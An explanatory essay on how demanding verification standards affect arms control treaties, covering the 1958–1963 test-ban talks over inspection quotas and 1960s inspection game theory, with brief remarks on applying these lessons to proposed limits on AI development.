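# Demands for airtight verification as an obstacle to international agreements

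## What verifying a treaty means, and the dispute over how much is enough

Arms control treaties commit states to give up certain activities, such as testing nuclear weapons or deploying a certain class of missile. Verification is how each party judges whether the others are keeping the agreement. No treaty removes every chance of secret cheating, so governments and legislatures have argued since the 1940s over how much of that risk to accept. Some demand airtight verification and treat any realistic chance of undetected cheating as a reason to reject an agreement. Others reply that no treaty can meet that standard, and that the alternative to an imperfect treaty is usually no treaty. The dispute began with nuclear weapons and now extends to proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

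Supporters and opponents of a ban on underground nuclear tests can agree on the facts about detection and still disagree about the treaty. Distant seismometers record the shaking from an underground explosion, but the signal from a small one can resemble an earthquake or disappear into background noise. A state could also weaken the signal by setting off its bomb inside a large underground cavity, a technique called cavity decoupling. Daley (2026) describes both sides' arguments in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy. Opponents stressed the assumptions about geology and construction that most favoured a cheating state, and insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard the evasion would be to carry out and what a state would suffer if its rivals caught it.

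*The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, illustrates the dispute with rough numbers. Seismologists can calculate the chance that a given network would identify a test of a given size. If that chance is 30 per cent, a supporter may think it enough to deter a government planning a secret test, while an opponent who wants assurance of catching the test may ask for 90 per cent. Further seismological research would not show which of them is right. When the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against approving the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, the physicist Richard Garwin thought the treaty was greatly in the country's interest, as he explained in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security*. An opponent quoted by the Acronym Institute thought that "militarily significant" tests could go ahead "with little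 or no risk of detection".

### Monitoring, judgement and enforcement

Monitoring is the collection of data from satellites, seismometers, inspections or a state's own declarations. Verification uses those data to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. Ifft makes the same distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and adds that popular usage often conflates the two. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do once they have concluded that someone is cheating, such as protesting, imposing sanctions, rearming or withdrawing from the treaty.

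Much of the data comes from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Woolf's (2011) report for the US Congress, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, points out that a state would run these with or without a treaty. On-site inspections, however, need an agreement that lets foreign inspectors into the country. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* distinguishes baseline inspections, which establish what a state has at the start, from routine visits and from challenge inspections, which are prompted by suspicion.

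Each stage can fail while the others work. Monitoring fails when nobody is looking in the right place. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that US intelligence would spot new construction at a known Soviet test site immediately but might miss the same construction in a remote region for months.

Judgement can fail even when the data are plentiful. In the 2002 Moscow Treaty, the United States and Russia promised to cap their deployed strategic warheads without agreeing on which ones counted. Each side declared a number, and Woolf writes that neither could confirm the other's. Judgement can also lead to false accusations. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites.

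Enforcement fails when a government knows of a violation and does nothing. An article by Senator Malcolm Wallop, held in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983), cites the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who later admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles. The strategist Fred Iklé made the general point in a 1961 article, which Roberts discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (2001). If the injured side only restores the military position that held before the treaty, a cheat can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even", however good the sensors are.

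### Missed violations and false alarms

Monitoring data rarely show conclusively whether a party has violated a treaty, so a government has to decide how much evidence it needs before it makes an accusation. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms, in which it accuses a party that has complied, but causes it to miss more violations. O'Neill (1991), in the game-theoretic paper *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that a system can catch every violation if it declares one on any evidence, however weak. The treaty would then collapse under false accusations, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

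O'Neill also explains why two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The odds that a rival is cheating, given new evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by the strength of that evidence (how many times likelier it is if the rival is cheating than if it is complying). If a satellite picture has a strength of four, an analyst who began by putting the chance of cheating at 10 per cent should raise it to about 31 per cent, while a colleague who began at 50 per cent should raise it to 80 per cent.

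By the same arithmetic, better monitoring can make a suspicious picture more ambiguous, even as it deters cheating. Suppose monitoring improves until a suspicious picture has a strength of six, and the second analyst, concluding that a rival would hardly dare cheat under such scrutiny, lowers the starting figure to 10 per cent. A suspicious picture now leaves that analyst only 40 per cent sure that the rival is cheating, far less sure than before. O'Neill warns that a call to eliminate ambiguity is an attractive slogan for people who want to block worthwhile agreements.

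Violations differ in seriousness as well as visibility. A late declaration and a hidden missile force both break a treaty, but a violation is significant only if it is large enough to change the balance between the parties. SIPRI describes three schools of American thought. The "substantive" school cared mainly about significant violations. The "legalistic" school cared about every breach, partly because a state that gets away with small ones may try larger ones. The "metaphysical" school wanted proof that no cheating had occurred, and its motto was "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". That statement is always true of any country, so no inspection could refute it.

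Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability, and the preparations for it need not be illegal. Ifft notes that the test-ban treaty forbids nuclear explosions but not preparing for them. A party could therefore prepare lawfully, withdraw and test soon afterwards.

### The argument against airtight standards

Critics of airtight standards rest their case on four premises.

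1. **No system detects everything.** Woolf says flatly that no treaty is "100% verifiable". Evidence can prove a violation, but it can never prove that none exists. Extra inspections narrow the uncertainty at a price, since the access that reassures one side may expose the other's military or commercial secrets. A government that insists on certainty has in effect decided against every treaty.

2. **Partial detection can deter.** A would-be cheat weighs the gain against the chance of discovery and what would follow, so even a modest chance may be enough if the consequences are bad. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, makes the related point that uncertainty about discovery can itself discourage cheating. Concealment also costs money, and Woolf adds that it may reduce a government's confidence that its hidden weapons will work.

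3. **Small violations may not matter.** Harold Brown, US defence secretary under President Carter, described a "double bind" facing the Soviet Union: cheating small enough to hide would be too small to affect the military balance, and cheating large enough to affect it would come to light in time for a response.

4. **Refusing the treaty leaves rivals unrestrained and less observed.** Without an agreement the rival may lawfully do everything the treaty would have banned, and the inspectors stay at home. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019) argues that the information agreements provide increasingly defines their success. Even Senator Jon Kyl, in remarks that Woolf quotes, warned in 2009 that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" when START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired.

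The critics therefore conclude that a government should compare a treaty with what it would face and know without one. Brown made this point when a senator asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband came home and called himself "adequately faithful". Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative offered. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) published similar advice, that officials who cannot verify a treaty effectively should say so but can still pursue it if they judge it to be in the national interest.

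The first premise is almost a matter of logic. The second and third are only about what *can* or *may* happen, and the third depends heavily on the size of existing arsenals. An example from SIPRI shows both the strength and the weakness of the third premise. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosive material counted monitoring as good enough if it would probably detect secret production above a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. Compared with that stockpile, a hidden addition of one per cent a year looks trivial. But it would be enough for at least 1,000 bombs a year, and Brown doubted that any president could defend such a margin in public. If the parties start with none of the banned weapon, the first hidden one may matter much more.

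### The argument for refusing a weakly verified treaty

Opponents of weakly verified treaties accept that perfect verification is unattainable, but they deny that an imperfectly verified treaty is generally better than none. Their argument also has four premises.

1. **An undetected cheater gains while honest parties hold back.** If the United States observed a complete test ban while the Soviet Union tested in secret, Dewey argued, only Moscow would modernise its arsenal. Without the treaty both could test, so the honest party might be worse off for having signed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that weak monitoring can corrupt parties that would rather comply: a state that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first.

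2. **Open societies comply more than closed ones.** Journalists, opposition politicians and congressional hearings make it hard for an American government to break a treaty quietly. Dewey thought that Moscow could learn much of what it needed by following the US media, while Soviet secrecy gave Washington no comparable assurance. Equal limits on paper would then bind one side more tightly.

3. **A treaty breeds complacency.** Wallop describes how this happens. Politicians who have staked their reputations on an agreement fear that the evidence of cheating will not convince the public. If they do declare a violation, they must propose a costly response. Negotiations are usually under way, so it is never a good time to accuse, and each ally finds in the others a reason to keep quiet.

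4. **Some violations are decisive at once.** The promise to detect cheating "in time" assumes that there will be time. If a short lead lets the cheat win a war or lock in a lasting advantage, discovery may come too late for any response to help.

SIPRI disputes the second premise. It sees no logical link between a state's secrecy and its trustworthiness, and notes that a centralised government may find it easier to ratify a treaty and make its own officials comply. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks dictatorships are bound to cheat, but it doesn't address Dewey's narrower point that a closed state has a better chance of hiding its cheating.

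The third premise is a weaker argument for strict verification than its users sometimes suppose. If democracies ignore the violations they detect, airtight monitoring would only reveal more violations for them to ignore. Wallop saw this, and thought that quarrels over whether the Soviets had technically broken a treaty distracted from the military balance. His complaint is an argument against arms control with a determined adversary at any level of verification.

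### What would favour each side

One fact that would help either case is how the smallest violation that monitors would probably catch compares with the smallest that would matter. Brown's double bind holds only if the first is smaller than the second. If a significant violation can fall below the detection threshold, the opponents' first premise applies fully.

What governments do after a violation is detected matters as much. Cases in which exposure led a violator to stop, or brought a response that cancelled its gain, would support the view that partial detection deters cheating. Repeated known violations that drew no response would support Wallop's view.

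What would happen without a treaty needs as much scrutiny as the treaty itself. The case for an imperfect treaty is strong if inspectors can see things that satellites cannot, or if a rival would build more weapons without it. The case is weaker if national intelligence would find the same things and the treaty restrains only the party that complies.

Baker's summary of the nuclear record supports both sides of the dispute. The strongest verification systems have had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors missed serious violations, including undeclared nuclear facilities. But the weapons programmes behind those facilities were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. Every one of the strongest systems also grew out of a weaker one, so a government that had refused the early versions might never have obtained the later ones.

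A complaint about verification can be a cover for opposition to the agreement itself, which makes any case harder to interpret. SIPRI cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's claim that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, which found that many of the officials involved opposed the idea of a ban. If objectors raise their demands when monitoring improves, instead of softening them, verification was probably not their main concern, though the objection may still be sound.

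Finally, it matters whether other parties can respond to a violation before the violator gains an advantage. If a state adds a few missiles to a large arsenal, others have months or years to react. Daley raises a harder possibility for AI, that a large enough lead might be lasting and decisive. If monitors discovered a prohibited training run (the computation that produces an AI model) only after its developers had finished and copied the model, they would be providing what Daley calls information, but not warning.

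## The test-ban talks of 1958–1963 and the number of inspections

Nuclear testing became a diplomatic issue because of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, and many doctors and biologists warned that such tests were spreading radioactive material around the world. By 1958 the three nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) were willing to discuss a ban. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first study how to monitor one, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. The Soviet government saw the scientists' meeting as a formality before a treaty, while the American government thought it would show whether a treaty was feasible.

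### The experts' control system

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. The experts had little difficulty with detecting tests in the air and the oceans, because these produce sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect debris from a one-kiloton explosion in the air within 5 to 20 days. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. The debris from a deep underground test stays trapped, and only seismic waves escape.

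Earthquakes and underground explosions produce the same kinds of seismic wave. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a technical history of the talks, explains the one test the experts accepted for telling them apart. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. But when the event is small or far away, background noise can hide that first movement.

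The experts had data from just one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. A station in Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, had recorded it, but Jacobson and Stein (1966) doubt that anyone there would have noticed the signal without being told of the test in advance. Their book, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, is a history of the negotiations based partly on interviews with the participants.

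The experts used this single case to work out how many stations, or control posts, a worldwide network would need. The number depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify.

| Design | Control posts | Events it would identify, by Western estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | 90% at 20 kilotons, 50% at 5, 5% at 1 |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus 10 ships | 90% at 5 kilotons, few at 1 |
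| American | about 650 | 90% at 1 kiloton |

Harold Brown, the future defence secretary, worked out the American design with another young physicist, Richard Latter. The Soviet delegation made clear it would not accept so many posts, and both sides settled on the British design. Nobody in Washington had decided how large an explosion the United States could accept missing. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told the American scientists to treat their task as purely technical. When their chairman, James Fisk, asked whether the British design carried an acceptable risk, he could not get an answer.

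The experts expected the network to leave between 20 and 100 events of around five kilotons unexplained each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection. The Soviet side wanted an international commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each power.

### New data and the "big hole"

The agreement among the scientists lasted less than five months. In October 1958, just before a voluntary moratorium on testing began, the United States set off a series of underground explosions called Hardtack II. Two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave useful seismic records, which implied that seismologists had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. The correction was small, from magnitude 4.25 to 4.06, but weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions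 of a given size. American officials now thought the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

The US delegation presented the new data in Geneva in January 1959. The Soviet side refused to consider them, objecting that the seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. This objection was weak. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. But Romney's numbers proved badly wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists estimated that the Soviet Union and China had roughly zero earthquakes a year that they could not tell apart from explosions.

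A second setback was a calculation by Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, Richard's brother. An ordinary buried explosion crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. Latter calculated that the walls of a sufficiently large cavity would flex and spring back, so that much less of the energy would escape as seismic waves. He claimed that such decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would hide all but the very largest tests. A government panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a factor of about ten more likely. Chemical explosions in 1960 confirmed the principle but gave a reduction below 300. In 1963 Romney still told Congress that the factor could be 200.

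Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. They eventually conceded that the theory of decoupling was sound, but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. American experience partly supported them. In 1962 US engineers planned a cavity for a test of only a tenth of a kiloton and expected it to take a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had cost more than that, and they had not started on the cavity. A cheating state would also have had to keep the digging secret. Richards and Zavales conclude that decoupling is much less practical than people believed in 1963.

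### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a compromise treaty that would ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. Inspectors would visit about 30 per cent of the unidentified events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the threshold the next month, on condition that nobody tested below it either, but did not say how many inspections it would allow. By March 1961 it was offering three a year.

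The threshold was better for the United States than its negotiators knew. They converted magnitude (m) to explosive yield in kilotons (Y) with a formula based on Nevada rock, m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, which gives about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. At the later Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, explosions of a given size produced stronger signals, so 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 2.5 kilotons.

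At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union abandoned the moratorium and began its largest test series yet, after months of secret preparation. The American weapons laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for testing. The Soviet Union violated no treaty, since none was in force, but people who feared breakout now had a real example. Seismometers could not have prevented it, because preparing for a test makes no seismic signal.

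Better detection research led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. Project Vela, the US research programme on detecting tests, found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with earlier estimates of 100. In 1962 the United States abandoned the magnitude threshold, proposed a ban on all tests, and cut its request to between eight and ten inspections.

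Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 offering two or three inspections, and said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also told a Soviet scientist that the United States would lower its figure if Moscow accepted the principle of inspection. Khrushchev said he took these conversations to mean that three would be enough for an agreement, and persuaded his ministers on that basis. In February 1963 the United States lowered its figure to seven, but the two sides got no closer.

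### What the two numbers rested on

Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of verification politics, describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Neither government had calculated its number from the seismology. Khrushchev insisted that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering three only to get an agreement. He said that after the Americans refused the offer, he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

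The American case for more than three inspections a year rested on deterrence. William Foster, who led the US arms control agency, pointed out that inspectors would need to save one or two visits for the end of the year, or a country could wait until none were left and then test. Saving two from a quota of three would leave only one for the rest of the year. But this reasoning doesn't show that seven were needed. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would reportedly have settled for six, and Wiesner thought five enough.

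Little separated the two sides. In August 1962 the United States expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would cover 9 to 14 per cent of them and three visits 4 to 6 per cent. In practice, inspectors would have used satellite pictures and other intelligence to choose the most suspicious events, improving the odds under either quota.

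Inspectors who reached the right place might also find nothing. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the explosion had taken place needed more than two months to find radioactive material. Under the American proposal of 1963, inspectors would normally have had six weeks. Scientists from Project Vela said only that an inspection had some chance of identifying a test, and they could not estimate how much.

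The Soviet government said it feared espionage. Khrushchev wanted inspectors to travel without cameras, in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows. The Western governments agreed to Soviet planes, pilots and routes, and were willing to keep inspectors away from sensitive defence sites, provided there was a remedy if the Soviets abused this exception. Kennedy promised not to use the visits to gather other intelligence. None of this satisfied Khrushchev, who declared in July 1963 that his country would "not open its doors to NATO intelligence agents".

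A compromise on five inspections would still have left much to negotiate. The two sides had not agreed on how large an area inspectors could search (the Americans proposed up to 500 square kilometres), who would lead the teams, or what would make an event suspicious enough to inspect. They also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, of which Washington again wanted seven and Moscow offered three. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the inspection procedures until the West accepted their number.

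An American test in New Mexico in December 1961 had shown that the procedures mattered. Seismologists misjudged its location and estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was actually about 350 metres. Under the criteria Moscow had proposed, the test would have counted as an earthquake, and inspectors would have had no right to visit.

### The treaty of 1963

In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban all tests except those underground, and for the first time he did not also demand a moratorium on underground tests. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled a treaty ten days later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any others that spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. It provides for no inspectors or control posts and does not mention verification,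 so each party relies on its own instruments to detect violations.

Those instruments did not work equally well everywhere. A Pentagon panel had concluded in 1962 that the United States could adequately detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans but would have difficulty detecting tests in space. The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty 80 to 19 in September 1963, accepting a weakly monitored ban on space tests even though doubts about underground monitoring had helped to block a full ban.

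The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Did the inspection dispute cost the world a full ban?

Kennedy would have struggled to get a comprehensive test ban through the Senate even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections a year, although the popular account blames the loss of the treaty on a difference of four inspections. Approval needed 67 votes, and in May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 for the American proposal after his staff surveyed senators privately. A treaty with three inspections would have won fewer votes. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a full ban with any number of inspections.

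The Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed the proposal. They thought seven inspections were too few to deter cheating. They also objected that the treaty would forbid tests with "essentially no probability of detection", an objection that only a treaty permitting small tests would have met.

Many weapons scientists wanted to keep testing for its own sake. Edward Teller, the best-known opponent of a ban, warned that a treaty on Soviet terms would be an unpoliced moratorium. But he also opposed the partial treaty, whose violations would be far easier to detect, because he wanted to study weapons effects in the atmosphere. The partial treaty still allowed underground tests, which Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and the Joint Chiefs saw as an advantage. Bradbury supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The Joint Chiefs made the same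 demand, and Kennedy agreed to it.

Soviet motives are harder to judge. Khrushchev's story of a misunderstanding is plausible, and some American officials conceded that the Soviets might honestly have misread the private talks. But the story is his own later account, and his government's refusal to discuss procedures suggests it did not seriously want inspections. He withdrew the offer of three in June 1963. When the Americans raised a full ban again in Moscow the next month, their seismologist was told that all his Soviet counterparts were out of town or busy.

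The gap between three and seven inspections probably did not decide the outcome in 1963. The wider doubt about detecting small tests did more damage, because it gave senators and generals a respectable reason to refuse. If strict verification demands prevented an agreement, they more likely did so in 1960, when both governments had accepted a threshold of magnitude 4.75. Even then, the two governments had not agreed on inspections or the status of smaller tests, and relations worsened after a summit meeting collapsed that May.

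The doubt turned out to be exaggerated. In the early 1960s seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker waves along the earth's surface than earthquakes with equally strong deep waves. Comparing the two kinds of wave distinguished explosions from earthquakes far better than looking for the first movement of the ground. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network, and that the network would have improved on that standard about tenfold. Senators in 1963 could not have known this, but they could have compared the risks with and without a full ban. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, had estimated that under a full ban the Soviet Union could hide tests of up to two or three kilotons in loose soil, enough to study most of the important scientific principles, and larger tests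 in a cavity. Without a full ban, both countries could test underground at any size.

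## How much detection deters cheating: theory from the 1960s

While diplomats argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven, mathematicians in the United States were using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out what a given number of inspections could achieve. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, traces the first serious attempts to studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned in the early 1960s.

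Finkelstein (1962) explained in *Arms Inspection* that inspectors can warn the victim of a violation and reassure parties that the others are complying, but the mathematicians concentrated on deterrence.

### The deterrence threshold

Take a state that is considering one secret nuclear test. It gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if inspectors catch it, both compared with what it would have if it complied. If the probability of detection is p, cheating brings it on average

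(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is the better choice when this average is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus derives the same condition in the form of a ceiling on the probability that a violation escapes detection. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. A 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a state that would lose nine times what it hoped to gain, but the chance must be 50 per cent if the loss would only equal the gain.

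The formula assumes that a state judges a gamble by its average result, knows the penalty and the chance of detection, and is considering a single violation. Real governments know the penalty and the chance of detection only roughly, and some leaders take gambles that look bad on average.

A hypothetical example applies the formula to the dispute of 1963. Suppose a country has 50 ambiguous seismic events a year, one of which is a secret test. Inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit the site. Three inspections then have a 6 per cent chance (3/50) of catching the test, and seven have a 14 per cent chance. Suppose also that the gain from an undetected test is 10, in arbitrary units.

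| Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed to deter | Three inspections (6%) | Seven inspections (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Too few | Too few |
| 90 | 10% | Too few | Enough |
| 200 | 4.8% | Enough | Enough |

Seven inspections deter the test if the penalty is above about 61, and three deter it if the penalty is above about 157. The four extra inspections therefore matter only if the penalty is between those two figures. Nobody could say whether three inspections were enough without estimating what would happen to a state that got caught.

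The example assumes that inspectors recognise every test they visit, but in practice they might reach the right place and find nothing. If they recognised only half the tests they visited, the detection probabilities would fall to 3 and 7 per cent. Neither quota would then deter a state facing a loss of 90, and only the quota of seven inspections would deter one facing a loss of 200.

The inspecting government also has to guess how much its rival wants to cheat, and O'Neill's model includes this uncertainty. If the penalty is 90 but the gain could be anything from 5 to 30, the threshold could be anything from 5 to 25 per cent. A cautious official will plan for the higher figure and a less cautious one may not, so two people who agree about the seismology and the penalty can still disagree in good faith about how many inspections are needed.

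### Repeated violations

A state that cheats repeatedly is more likely to get caught. If each violation carries an independent detection probability p, the chance that inspectors catch at least one of n violations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a country secretly tested once a year, three inspections a year would have a 27 per cent chance of catching it within five years and a 46 per cent chance within ten. Seven inspections a year would raise those chances to 53 and 78 per cent.

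Supporters of imperfect treaties often rely on this arithmetic, but it helps deterrence only if a cheating state has to complete a series of tests before it gains much. If every test instead brings a gain that the state keeps even if inspectors catch it later, the state faces the same choice each year. A detection probability too low to deter the first test is then also too low to deter the tenth.

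If the gain comes only at the end of a series of violations, deterrence depends on the cumulative probability of detection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the example of a state that steals nuclear material in small amounts, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. In the example with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, three inspections a year cannot deter a state that needs one test but can deter a state that needs two, because the chance of getting caught at least once rises to 11.6 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold.

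### Dresher's inspection game

So far the inspectors have chosen at random from a complete list of the year's events. In practice they would have to decide as the events occurred, and the inspected state could count their visits and wait to cheat until none were left. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher modelled this problem with an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items in a longer series, such as the seismic events recorded under a test ban.

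The game has two players, an inspector and an inspected state, and lasts for n periods. The inspector has m inspections. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect and the state decides whether to violate, without knowing what the other has chosen. The state can violate at most once. If it violates during an inspection, the inspector catches it and scores +1. If it violates at any other time, the inspector scores −1. If it never violates, the inspector scores 0. The state's score is always the negative of the inspector's.

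Each period leaves a shorter game of the same kind, so the whole game can be solved backwards from the end. Write V(n, m) for the inspector's average score when both sides play as well as they can. At the start, the inspector faces these possibilities:

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | V(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | V(n − 1, m) | −1 |

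Two rules complete the definition. If at least as many inspections as periods remain, the state does not dare to violate, and V is 0. If periods remain but no inspections do, the state can violate without being caught, and V is −1.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p.

- If the state complies in the first period, an inspection there has been wasted and leaves the second period open, which costs the inspector 1. Holding the inspection back keeps the second period safe and costs nothing. The average score is −p.
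- If the state violates in the first period, the inspector scores +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. The average score is 2p − 1.

The inspector does not know what the state will do, so the best choice is the probability that makes the two average scores equal. Setting −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3, and the inspector's average score is −1/3 whatever the state does. By the same reasoning, the state should violate in the first period with probability 1/3.

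If the inspector had published a timetable, the state would have violated in the uninspected period, and the score would have been −1. Keeping the date secret cuts the inspector's average loss by two-thirds with no additional inspections.

In the solution, the inspector holds the inspection back two times out of three because it deters the state only while it remains unused. William Foster gave the same reason for saving visits.

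For a game of any length, von Stengel gives Dresher's solution as

V(n, m) = − C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m things from n. With 50 events, the inspector's average score is about −0.88 with three inspections and −0.73 with seven, so neither quota does much better than no inspections at all. Dresher's scoring makes the penalty for getting caught equal to the gain from escaping, and the simple formula would then require a detection probability of 50 per cent.

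### How later versions change the result

Dresher treated the inspector's gain as the state's loss, which is odd for a treaty. An inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, because a caught violation means the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. The mathematician Michael Maschler changed the scoring in 1966 to reflect this. He also let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance, though not the dates. If the state believes the announcement, it complies as long as any inspections remain. In the two-period game, suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one. By von Stengel's formulas, announcing the odds then cuts the inspector's average loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

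O'Neill doubts that governments can make such commitments credible. A government that announces how much evidence will trigger an accusation may later have to accuse a state it thinks is innocent, and wreck a treaty it wants to keep. Its rival can see that the government would prefer to stay silent in that case.

The value of holding inspections back depends on what happens after a detection. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis consider someone who has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one in a river each day. Legal disposal of a load costs half as much as getting caught dumping it, and the game continues after a detection. An inspector with only one inspection should then use it on the first day with probability 1 in 2. If the first detection ends the game, as in von Stengel's version, the probability is 1 in 21. A small risk is enough there, because a violator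 caught on the first day would lose all later gains.

An inspector usually doesn't know whether a violation has already gone undetected or how many more the state intends. In von Stengel's version, the inspector doesn't need this information to work out the best inspection odds, because they depend only on the number of periods and inspections left.

### False alarms

The chance that an alarm is wrong depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious events are violations, and that the monitoring system raises an alarm for 90 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of innocent events. Out of 1,000 suspicious events, 50 are violations and 950 are innocent. The system raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are correct.

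If only 1 per cent of the events were violations, about 8 per cent of the same system's alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would be wrong in about eleven cases out of twelve.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. A state that expects to face accusations even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. Avenhaus includes this in the threshold. If a complying state faces a false accusation with probability a, and the accusation costs it F, inspectors need

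p > (G + a × F) / (G + L).

In the earlier example, seven inspections gave a 14 per cent chance of detection, which was enough to deter a state that stood to gain 10 from cheating and lose 90 if caught. If that state also faces a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and losing 50 as a result, the detection probability needed to deter it rises from 10 to 15 per cent, and seven inspections are no longer enough.

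On-site inspections can therefore help by showing that a country has not cheated, as well as by catching violations. O'Neill imagines a treaty that allows inspectors to drill for radioactivity whenever seismometers give a suspicious reading. The inspectors might still miss some explosions, but they would almost never mistake an earthquake for one.

However, better evidence can lead to more cheating. In one of O'Neill's numerical examples, an improved test cuts the false-alarm rate from 20 to 10 per cent and raises the detection rate from 44 to 46 per cent. With the better test, the inspecting government accuses less readily. Its rival anticipates this, and the probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. Both governments still prefer the new test because it leads to far fewer false accusations.

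### Iklé's objection: what happens after detection?

All these calculations take the penalty as given. Fred Iklé, then at RAND, thought the penalty was where deterrence was most likely to fail. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would deter a state only if it feared the consequences would outweigh its gains from cheating. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?".

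As Roberts recounts, Iklé expected the injured government to have reasons for doing nothing. It might consider its long-term policies more important than punishing a past violation. World opinion would not help much, because people forget quickly. A democratic government would also need evidence that its public accepted as authoritative and impartial, which made it easier for democracies to ignore violations, as Britain had under Baldwin.

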